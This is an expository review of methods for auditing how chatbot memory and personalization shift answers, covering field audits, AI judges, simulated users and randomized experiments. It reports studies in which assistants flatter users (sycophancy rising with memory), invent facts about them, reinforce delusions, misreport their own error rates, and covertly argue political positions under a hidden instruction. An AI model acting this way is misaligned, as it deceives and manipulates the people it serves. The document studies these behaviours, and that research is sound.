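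A different weakness of the Tesla result is that the field and API answers differed in much more than memory, since the consumer product has its own system prompt, settings and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the difference that remains without personalization. They used new accounts with memory and chat history off, and submitted each question to the chatbot and the API within seconds of each other. The API was still 3.4 percentage points more accurate across seven systems and nine benchmarks. Adding circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests did not reliably close the gap.

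The difference can be much larger for sensitive behaviour. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. The 2025 field study shows convincingly that API tests miss much of what users see, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to personalization. To isolate the effect of memory, an auditor has to compare the same product with memory on and off.

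### Why each question has to be asked more than twice

Comparing one answer with memory on to one with memory off is not enough to show memory's effect, because a chatbot's answers also vary by chance. Suppose ChatGPT's answer to a question about tariffs scores either 0 or −1 for slant, with equal probability, whether memory is on or off, so memory has no effect on slant. An auditor who asks once in each setting will still get two different scores half of the time, for an average gap of 0.5 points, and may wrongly conclude that memory affects slant.

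Asking a second time with memory off exposes the mistake. The two memory-off answers also differ by 0.5 points on average, although nothing but chance separates them. This average is the noise floor. In symbols, the auditor calculates

excess gap = average |on − off| − average |off − off′|

where "on" and "off" are the scores in the two settings, "off′" is the score of the second memory-off answer, and the bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. Here the excess gap is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct.

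Now suppose memory lowers both possible scores by one point, to −1 or −2. The four equally likely pairings of a memory-on and a memory-off answer have gaps of 1, 2, 0 and 1, which average 1. The excess gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although memory shifted the answers by 1. If memory instead only raised the chance of a −1 from 50% to 60%, the excess gap would be 0. An excess gap above zero is evidence that memory changes answers, but its size can greatly understate the change.

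An auditor who cares about direction can use a second measure,

shift toward own side = average of d × (on − off)

where d is +1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats. Chance variation in this measure is as likely to be positive as negative, so it cancels out over many users. Asking twice still makes the estimate more precise, but it's no longer needed to avoid a false effect.

The Princeton extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The project's summary compares the on-off gap with the gap between two memory-off answers, as in the formula above, while its diagram refers more generally to the gap between answers in the same setting. The choice could affect the result because memory may make answers less predictable, for instance if the software retrieves different old chats each time. If the floor is calculated only from memory-off answers, all of that extra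 unpredictability counts as an effect of memory. Including the memory-on pairs would move some of it into the floor.

Repeating a test can also affect the results. With memory on, the first question becomes part of the user's history, and the assistant may draw on it when answering the second. Auditors can limit this by varying the order of the settings and deleting each test chat before starting the next, although deleting a chat may not delete a memory the assistant has already saved from it.

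### What the Princeton audit found

Personalized and unpersonalized answers differed by 0.12 SD more than the noise floor, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. Answers also moved 0.10 SD toward the participant's own side, but the evidence for this shift is weaker, since one this large would occur by chance up to one time in 20. If both parties' answers move by that much, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get answers 0.2 SD further apart than they would without memory.

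The excess gap shows that personalized responses differ in slant, but it doesn't establish that they "contain more partisan slant", as the project's summary states, because a different answer can be closer to neutral. In one of the project's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so it moved toward the user's side by becoming balanced. In the other example, the answer to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate.

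The judges found such a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but with two cases this could easily be a coincidence. The difference in slant was largest for questions about news and seems to have come mostly from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, a detail that Tameez (2026) highlighted for the journalism site Nieman Lab in an item also titled *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*.

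These figures may change, as the researchers called them preliminary when publishing them within a week of the election and promised a fuller report with more experiments. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) republished the post on November 18 with the same headline figures, which were still preliminary.

An average shift of 0.10 SD is small, but it may combine many users whose answers did not change with a few whose answers changed a lot. ChatGPT has little stored information about some users. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined exports donated by more than 1,200 ChatGPT users and found saved memories for only 766 of them. If memory had no effect on a third of Princeton's participants, the average shift among the rest would be 0.15 SD. The actual share is unknown, and ChatGPT's newer memory can also use past chats that produced no saved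 memory.

### Volunteers and their questions

People who let researchers into their chatbot accounts may differ from people who refuse. In the 2025 study, 1,606 people started the survey and 800 finished it. Those who left said they did not want to create or log into an account, or that the chatbot was too slow. The first group matters more because people who guard their accounts may also tell a chatbot more private things, so the study could miss some of the most personalized answers.

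If reliable figures exist for the whole user base, an auditor can give more weight to participants from underrepresented groups, such as older people. This corrects only for traits the auditor has measured, so it helps to record how long each person has used the assistant and how much it has stored about them, which probably affect the answers more than age does. Asking each participant more questions is no substitute for recruiting more people, because all of one user's answers draw on the same history. Princeton's data therefore cover only 160 histories, however many answers the extension collected.

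Taking part in an audit can also change a user's account. The 2025 survey told participants to switch memory on and invited them to fill in custom instructions, so some answers may have been more personalized than usual. After looking at their stored memories, 91% of participants said they would keep using memory, but by the end of the study only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. An auditor who returned to the same people a year later might find that many had changed their settings because of the first audit.

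The use of set questions also casts doubt on the results. A user who never discusses politics with ChatGPT will not encounter its political slant, while a user who does may ask in a way that reveals their own views, such as why the other party is ruining the country. The polished wording of an audit can also affect the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) presents evidence that models adjust their answers to political tests according to who seems to be asking. It proposes systematically varying the asker's identity and reporting how the results change. A field audit includes real variation in identity, but a sudden series of carefully balanced questions could still look like a researcher's work.

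Auditors could take their questions from real conversations instead. Users can export their chat logs, and auditors could collect these, rewrite common questions without personal details and have other participants ask them. Fang and colleagues (2026), who built a tool that shows people patterns in their own exported chats, found that people considered exporting a nuisance and saw risks to their privacy. A simpler improvement is to ask participants whether they would ever ask a chatbot each of the audit's set questions. Auditors could then report results separately for the questions people consider realistic.

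### What remains when memory is off

According to the Princeton researchers, the model can often access the user's full name, approximate location and product usage statistics even with memory off. If this information affects the answers, it does so in both settings, so comparing them does not measure its effect. The 0.12 SD is therefore an estimate of what memory adds, and the total effect of personalization could be larger.

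Asking the assistant what it knows about a user is not a reliable way to find out what information remains. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had participants ask ChatGPT what their name was. ChatGPT told 39% of those who had given a name in their custom instructions that it did not know it. Among those who had not given one, 24% still received a name, and 15 of these 36 names were wrong.

A better remedy is to add a third condition, in which auditors ask the same questions through a new account with no history, from the same state and on the same day. The difference between that account's answers and a real user's memory-off answers would show how much the name and usage data contribute. The API can't replace the new account, because it differs from the chatbot in other ways too.

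None of these comparisons shows which remembered detail changed an answer. To find out, a researcher has to control the memory directly. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents TRACE, a tool that changes the contents of a memory while keeping the question and the available search results fixed. This makes the cause clearer, but the researcher has to decide what the memory contains. A field audit can show which kinds of answer change for real users, and researchers can then use a controlled test to look for the reason.

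### Correcting the AI judges

Using judges from two companies protects against the quirks of one model, but both judges may share a bias. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the left, the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one answer's score from another's. Errors that depend on the assistant's memory of the user are more dangerous because subtraction doesn't remove them. For example, a judge might rate an answer as favouring the Democrats because it mentions the user's trade union, even though its account of the candidates is neutral.

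Human raters can check for this, but having them rate everything is expensive. Prediction-powered inference is a method that combines many AI ratings with a small number of human ones. The AI rates all N pairs of memory-on and memory-off answers, people rate a random n of them, and the auditor calculates

corrected average = average AI score over all N pairs + average of (human score − AI score) over the n pairs

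Suppose the AI judges find an average shift of 0.10 points toward the user's side in 2,000 pairs. People then rate 200 randomly chosen pairs from this set. On those 200 pairs, the AI average is 0.11 and the human average is 0.07, so the judges overstate the shift by 0.04. The corrected average is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

The correction also has a margin of error. If the difference between human and AI scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% margin is about ±0.07, so the true shift could still be zero. Using only the 200 human ratings would widen the margin to about ±0.13 if those ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point. To reduce it to ±0.03 using the AI ratings as well, the auditor would need about 700 human-rated pairs. When the effect is as small as the one Princeton found, human ratings of a few dozen answers are not enough. Having only 160 participants adds further uncertainty.

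Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, describe a version in which the auditor multiplies the AI scores by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the effect of the AI scores, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. With the best possible λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be from the human ratings alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI scores. If ρ is 0.8, this factor is 0.36, so each human rating is worth almost three used without AI scores.

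However, the auditor has to estimate the best λ from the same few human ratings. In tests where one AI model stood in for the human raters, Emmenegger and colleagues found that this made the margins of error too narrow when samples were very small. They therefore kept λ at 1 in their study of real human ratings, which tested whether the meaning of answers to questions about the 2024 US election changed when the prompt mentioned the user's race or party. The study covered 72 comparisons, each with 40 pairs of answers and five ratings per pair, for a total of 14,400 ratings from 5,760 people.

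Because they had only 40 pairs per comparison, they also used the other 71 comparisons to learn how AI scores typically relate to human ones. An auditor with several kinds of political question could do the same, while still using human ratings of each kind to correct the remaining error. The method can only bring the AI judges' scores closer to those of the human raters. Partisans often disagree about what is neutral, so the people rating political slant should come from both parties.

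### Why a field audit cannot detect a change of mind

Even with perfect ratings, a field audit measures only what the assistant told people, not how it affected them. A shift of 0.1 points in an answer's slant might persuade nobody, or it might matter a lot to an undecided voter who asks about politics every day. The participants in these audits asked their questions because researchers paid them to, so the answers may have affected them less than they would affect users who wanted to know.

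Surveying Princeton's participants again after the audit would not solve the problem. Each of them read all of their personalized and unpersonalized answers to the same questions before sharing, so nobody could serve as a baseline.

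## Tests with simulated users and replayed histories

A field audit needs hundreds of volunteers who let researchers see answers from their own accounts. Simulating users is cheaper. Researchers hold the question Q fixed and vary U, the material about the user that the model receives. If answers differ more between two simulated users than between repeated runs for the same user, the difference in U caused the extra variation. Researchers can also change one detail of U at a time to find out which details affect the answer, which is hard to do in a volunteer's account.

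These tests measure exposure, and only for the U that the researchers supplied. Their value depends on how closely that U resembles what the product would give the model for a real person. Researchers have used short invented profiles, lists of invented memories, real people's conversations, and artificial accounts trained through the product's own interface.

### Invented profiles

The quickest test is to write a few sentences about a person, put them before a question and send both through the API. An early example, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), examined whether ChatGPT's guardrails respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. The biographies described conservatives, teenagers and fans of every team in the National Football League, among others. ChatGPT wrote five for each group, and they do not represent the real groups, according to the study. An auditor may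 therefore learn little about those groups from a difference in results between two sets of biographies.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, used short profiles to measure how much models invent about their users. They assembled 150 personas with 15 attributes each, but gave the models only three facts about each persona, typically a job and one or two hobbies. Twelve models then performed six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the user or describing the user's apartment. A judge model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users into four classes. Grounded claims restate a fact, and reasonable claims add one step of common sense. Stereotypes rely on the person's job or group, and fabrications have no basis at all. The measure is

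over-inference rate = (stereotypes + fabrications) / all claims

The rate ranged from 35% to 49% across the models, with a mean of 41.6%. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. The judge's classifications matched a human annotator's on 90% of a sample of 400 claims. The models' own audits were less reliable. For example, Qwen3-8B estimated its own rate at 13%, while the judge's estimate was 49%.

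The rate also varied by task, from 27% to 59%. A model can hardly describe an apartment it has no information about without inventing details, and the judge counted such details even when the task required them. The 41.6% is therefore not the share of invented statements in ordinary answers.

Invented traits matter more if the software stores them. In a pilot with eight rounds of conversation, nine of the 12 models added inferred traits at a steady pace, and the models that added them fastest rarely removed any. But the pilot had only two personas, and the models had instructions to preserve earlier traits. It shows that invented traits can build up, but doesn't establish that they do so in commercial products.

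A short profile also makes every detail prominent. In a real account, the same detail might be one line among dozens, or the software might not retrieve it at all.

### Invented memories

A synthetic memory store imitates the notes that an assistant keeps about a user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts 4 to 16 invented memories into a realistic system prompt, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the memories were about a different subject from the question, and the model failed if one of these distorted its answer, an error called leakage. In another 200, the memories recorded a belief or trait of the user, and the question called for an objective answer. The model failed these cases if it was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the user without good reason. The remaining 100 cases required the model to use a memory, so that a model could not do well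 by ignoring all of its memories.

Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 98% for sycophancy. The researchers ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any answer failed, so these rates are higher than a user would see in a single answer. Their single-run results give medians of 28% and 87%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model on both, failed in 1.5% and 36% of single runs.

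Even the 87% is not an estimate of how often memory makes assistants sycophantic. A search program repeatedly altered the cases and favoured versions that made a set of models fail, and the researchers then checked the best candidates on other models. For leakage, the search produced 875 candidates, 200 of which entered the benchmark. Pulipaka and colleagues write that the sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real use, but cases selected because they cause failures cannot establish that.

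In a control test, replacing the memories for 50 questions with memories from other cases lowered sycophancy rates from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. With no memories, five models still failed in about 30% of cases on average. Some of these failures may not be real, because the judge could see the memories and may have counted answers that matched the user's belief by coincidence. Memory caused much of the sycophancy in these cases, but an auditor without a control would have attributed all of it to memory.

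A synthetic store doesn't reproduce how the product writes memories or which ones it selects. Selection can change the results greatly. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passes on only memories similar in meaning to the question. When they raised the required similarity from 0 to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to 0 and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Researchers who paste in every memory are testing a product with no filter, even if the real product has one. The synthetic store's format can also go out of date. ChatGPT now defaults to the memory summary that Zaman and Hoque describe, and a list of separate entries may imitate it poorly.

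*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests one memory at a time by comparing answers with and without it. The method uses one question where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where a change of circumstances makes it risky. For example, if a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague and the software wrongly records that the user is vegetarian, the risky question could be about the user's own birthday dinner at a steakhouse.

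Zhang and colleagues used these comparisons to decide whether software should store a memory. Their method matched users' own decisions in 75% of 1,079 cases, only slightly more than the 72% that storing everything would have matched. An auditor could still use the three kinds of question to find out what a memory does, as long as they run each version several times to establish the noise floor.

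### Real histories replayed to a model

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead of invented material. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Penn State University had 38 students from American colleges use the study's chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI model. The students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then sent several models new questions, each preceded by a student's whole history. In a separate condition, they used a memory profile that a model had distilled from the history.

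The study distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is advice that is too agreeable or flattering, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. For example, a model might explain a news story from a liberal angle to a liberal user without endorsing anything the user has said.

To measure agreement, the researchers adapted ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, all cases where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context, and the estimated change in percentage points with each kind of context.

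| Model | No context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

These estimates come from a regression that lets the effect differ by gender and politics, and the reported term applies to only eight of the 38 participants, those who were neither men nor liberals. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or politics, but a sample of 38 could easily miss one.

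The researchers also tried random conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the user. These raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For Gemini, that makes 3 of the 12 points attributable to the student's own history. The memory profile had no such control. It came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's context. Giving the model a stranger's profile with the same instruction would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the user's context.

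This appears to conflict with *PersistBench*, where swapping the memories removed most of the sycophancy. The results probably differ because Pulipaka and colleagues' search matched each question to its memories, while the students' histories were mostly unrelated to the ten conflicts. A memory can thus increase agreement by supplying a belief to agree with, and any long or personal context may increase it somewhat even without such a belief.

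To measure mirroring, Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without the student's history. The students rated how well each answer reflected their own views from 1 to 4. History made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model guessed very accurately than when it made no guess. According to the students, Claude inferred the views of 45% of them at least somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini the views of 71%.

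Students gave the two answers different ratings 48% of the time, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that context changes how people perceive the explanations. But two answers without history might also get different ratings, and the study did not measure how often.

Replaying a history preserves the messiness of real use, and researchers can repeat the test on each new model without going back to the participants. Other auditors cannot easily do the same, because the students took part on the condition that their individual queries stayed confidential. The histories also came from one kind of user and one continuous conversation with one model, and the memory profiles only approximate what consumer products store. Zewe reported in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that Jain considers involving people in evaluations expensive but thinks the study's findings justify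 it.

### Accounts trained through the product

Researchers can create an account, chat with the assistant as an invented person and let the product build its own memory, so they don't have to imitate the memory system. Auditors of video platforms have long used simulated accounts similarly. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, from diet to medical history, and included unusual details that a model would be unlikely to guess. A program then typed messages into each website as these people, revealing their attributes while asking for help with ordinary tasks.

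The researchers next deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They looked at the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each attribute in turn. They recovered 81% of the attributes from ChatGPT, 40% from Copilot, 34% from Gemini and 31% from Claude, counting any attribute that at least one of these methods revealed. Asking about individual attributes recovered an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory page showed. The difference was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. An auditor who reads only the memory page may therefore underestimate what can affect an answer.

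After deleting everything and waiting 48 hours, the researchers still got correct answers to 27% of the attribute questions from ChatGPT and 24% from Copilot, but to fewer than 1% from Claude and none from Gemini. Some attributes, such as sex or relationship status, have only a few common values, so a correct answer may be a guess. Asking the same questions through an account that never received the information would show how often guesses are correct. Until auditors know the reason for these results, they should use a new account as an unpersonalized baseline rather than a cleared one.

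The training script also affects what the product remembers. When the invented person pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", the share of attributes stored rose from 40% to 65% in Copilot and from 31% to 47% in Claude. Real users sometimes paste such text too, but nobody knows how often, so neither script shows what share would be stored for an average user.

*FORGETMENOT* measures what products store and disclose, not how memory changes their answers to other questions. To measure exposure, an auditor would train accounts for different people and then ask every account the same questions. This is slow. In the *FORGETMENOT* study, training accounts for two people on five free products took about 400 hours of automated conversation. Bot detection kept Grok out of the study, a limit of about 25 messages a day ruled out Mistral, and Perplexity and Meta AI withdrew their memory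 features before the researchers could include them.

### One model through two interfaces

Even with perfect profiles, tests that use the API may not show how the assistant behaves on the chat website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton study, compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the website with the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating the chatbot's behaviour. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas. Fourteen opening prompts gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back.

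ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with more harmful and fewer helpful behaviours on the website. An auditor therefore cannot correct API results by adding a fixed amount, because both the size and the direction of the error depend on the model.

Results can also depend on the date of the test. The researchers compared their ChatGPT-5 API results from early October 2025 with results on the same 14 prompts from mid-August, using the same AI judge for both. Harmful behaviours were roughly ten times as frequent as helpful ones in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed, even though the API version had the same name.

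The study used temporary chats, so it does not show what memory adds. Its human graders agreed only moderately, although the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) also found a gap between interfaces, in shopping advice. When researchers sent identical queries moments apart, the website and the API had only 12% of web domains in common for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Part of this gap is probably chance, since the same system also presented products differently when researchers repeated a query.

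### When a model plays the user

In automated tests of multi-turn conversations, another model usually plays the user. These simulated users are more polite and sycophantic than real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they said things like "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. *PRISM-X* (2026) rated users' sycophancy toward the assistant on a scale from 1 to 10, and simulated users averaged 3.41, compared with 1.18 for real users.

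Simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. In the customer-service tasks of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents succeeded 64% of the time with real people and up to 78% with simulated ones, who volunteered all the relevant information and never became truly frustrated. In an audit of sycophancy, a simulated user who rarely objects gives the assistant few chances to give in to objections. Using several simulators helps somewhat. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which covers 24 simulators, found that combining complementary ones brought their behaviour closer to that of real users.

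Even with improvements of this kind, the test would not measure influence on people, because a simulated user's change of opinion during the conversation is only text generated by a model.

### From a few profiles to a population

A set of profiles yields a set of separate results. To estimate average exposure across all users, the auditor has to weight each result by how common that kind of user is:

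population estimate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Here m is the result for a profile, such as the rise in sycophantic answers when memory is on, and w is the share of users the profile represents. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose memory raises the rate of sycophantic answers by 2 percentage points for people who use an assistant for practical tasks, by 30 points for people who confide in it about personal problems, and by 10 points for people who debate politics with it. The table gives the estimate under three sets of weights.

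| Profile | Effect of memory | Share of users | Equal weights | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | +2 | 80% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Personal problems | +30 | 5% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Political debate | +10 | 15% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Estimate | | +4.6 | +14 | +8.8 |

An auditor who averages the three profiles equally gets 14 points, about three times the correct figure of 4.6 for the average user. If people with personal problems send five times as many messages as the others, as the last column assumes, the correct figure for the average message is 8.8 points. Both 4.6 and 8.8 are legitimate, so an auditor has to say whether an estimate refers to the average user or the average message.

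Wrong weights distort the average only if results differ between profiles, and larger differences allow more distortion. The differences can be large. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), where simulated travellers talked to chat assistants, 77% of decisions ended in a recorded choice when the user was a concise planner, compared with 53% when the user was a skeptical comparer. With just these two kinds of user, the average would be 75% if a tenth of users were skeptical comparers and 65% if half were.

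Finding the correct shares is difficult. *RealCompanion* (2026) mentions a public collection of a million synthetic personas that match the demographics of the United States, but the users of a given assistant may differ from the country as a whole. Age and gender may also be the wrong traits to match, since Jain and colleagues found no significant effect of demographics on sycophancy. *PersonaEval* (2026) instead picks the 50 personas from such a collection that best fit the description of an app. This finds plausible users but does not show how common each kind is. The most useful shares would be based on how people use the assistant and what it has stored about them, which the provider is best placed to know.

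### Stereotyped personas and calibration

Getting the shares of each group right does not help if the profiles are stereotypes. Both people and models tend to write personas in which every detail fits the others, such as a nurse who is a woman and does yoga. Sun and colleagues tested whether this matters by including personas who defy expectations, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. All 12 models over-inferred more about the stereotypical personas, in 44.8% of claims on average, compared with 37.0% for the others. A test with only typical nurses and engineers would therefore probably exaggerate how much models over-infer about real nurses and engineers.

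Simulated users can also erase differences between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, they asked questions in 19% of their turns, compared with 10% for human participants overall and 4% for Nigerian participants. An auditor can reduce such errors by basing profiles on records donated by real users, and by changing a label such as religion while keeping the rest of the profile the same.

Only a comparison with real accounts reveals the remaining error. When researchers compared simulated users with 800 real ones, invented profiles came closest to the variety of real answers but could still get the content of those answers badly wrong. An auditor can correct for this in the same way as for a biased AI judge, by measuring the average gap between field and simulated results on the questions asked in both, then adding it to the simulated results.

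Suppose a test with simulated users estimates the average effect of memory at 14 points over 200 questions, and real users then ask a random 20 of these questions through their own accounts. If the average effect for those 20 is 15 points in the simulation and 6 with real users, the calibrated estimate for all 200 is 14 + (6 − 15) = 5 points. The simulation still helps because it covers the 180 questions that real users didn't ask. But if the simulated and real results correlate only weakly across questions, the 20 real results alone would give a better estimate.

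Another approach is to adjust the weights until the simulation reproduces the field average. This is risky with a single average, because many sets of weights fit it. In the example with three profiles, 80% practical users, 5% with personal problems and 15% who debate politics give 4.6 points, but so do 90.7%, 9.3% and 0%. The second set puts nearly twice as many people in the most affected group, those with personal problems. Matching several field results at once narrows the choice, and testing the chosen weights on questions not used in the fitting shows whether they generalize.

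Any calibration also becomes unreliable when the product changes. An auditor who had calibrated ChatGPT-5's API against the website in August 2025 would have had the wrong correction by October. Auditors could detect when the simulation no longer matches the product by repeating a small set of field questions after every known update, and at regular intervals in case of unannounced ones.

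## Randomized experiments on beliefs and habits

An experiment can measure a personalized assistant's influence even though no two treated users read the same words. Researchers randomly assign the rule that produces each user's responses, and later compare the beliefs and behavior of the treated and baseline groups.

The comparison has to include everyone assigned to the treated group, even people whose assistant never raised the subject of the study. If researchers kept only the treated users who had discussed economic policy with the assistant, they would be comparing people who talk to chatbots about the subject with a control group in which many people never do. Statisticians call the difference between the full groups the intention-to-treat effect.

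### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the experiment closest to everyday use. They built a chatbot platform with web search and voice, and recruited users by emailing almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used an assistant could bring a document, written by that assistant, describing their instructions and preferences. All participants then spent four weeks getting used to the platform before the main experiment began.

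In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The assistant was supposed to raise UBI only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. A control group of 1,106 had the assistant without this instruction. The other 632 also had the assistant without the instruction, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

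The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to the platform's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI at least once to 60% of the covert group.

The final survey asked three questions about UBI on five-point scales. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes 0.034 SD toward the side argued, or 0.05 points on the scale. One open conversation moved them 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. If the survey's question about paying every adult $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the covert arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from 0 to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing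 to about twice the estimate.

Timing explains part of the gap. Participants gave their answers right after the open conversation, but their last covert argument might have been weeks old. In earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. At that rate, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD would shrink to about 0.13 to 0.15 SD, still around four times the covert effect.

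### Scoring answers toward the side argued

The assistant argued for UBI with 519 people and against it with 903. If everyone moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction, average support for UBI would fall by only 0.009 SD, because most of the movement would cancel out. Velez and colleagues avoided this by scoring each person's support for the side the assistant argued, which meant reversing the sign of support for UBI when the assistant argued against it. An opponent who becomes more favorable to UBI and a supporter who becomes less favorable both get a higher score, so the researchers could average the two groups together. A field audit can similarly score an answer's slant toward the user's own side.

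Nobody argued with people in the control group, but the researchers still measured how far they moved toward the side the assistant would have taken, given their views before the study. Without this comparison, the usual drift of extreme answers toward milder ones would look like persuasion.

The same method works for any personalized treatment if researchers can state the expected direction of the effect for each user in advance. In this experiment the assistant argued against each user's view, so a positive effect means opinions moved closer together. To test whether an assistant reinforces what its users already think, an auditor would count movement toward each user's own side as positive, so a positive effect would mean opinions moved apart.

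### Why the covert arguments had so little effect

The assistant may have found too few opportunities to argue, or its arguments may have been too weak. To separate these explanations, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people it reached:

effect on people reached = effect on everyone assigned / increase in the share reached

The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the instruction's 0.034 SD effect on attitudes by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 SD for hearing the argument, assuming the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations. This is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a lack of opportunities to argue cannot fully explain why the hidden instruction had a smaller effect.

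The arguments were also brief. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for UBI had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats suggested the fewest, but they were not visibly more persuaded.

The platform's two models could persuade people. In a separate test, a single open conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when these experts had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses.

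Covert persuasion also made users more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). The treated group did not send measurably fewer messages during the study, so any commercial damage to the platform would have come later.

### What memory and profiles add

Every group in the UBI experiment had the same personalization, so it does not show what personalization adds. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who got relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's chatbot had a summary of each person's earlier sessions. Another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events and hobbies. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.

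Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it had no detectable effect on how close they felt to the chatbot, how useful or competent they found it, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a test of over-reliance. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more useful and competent with each session. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated use. That is plausible, but the number of sessions was not randomly assigned and each day had its own topic, so this evidence is weaker than the comparisons between groups.

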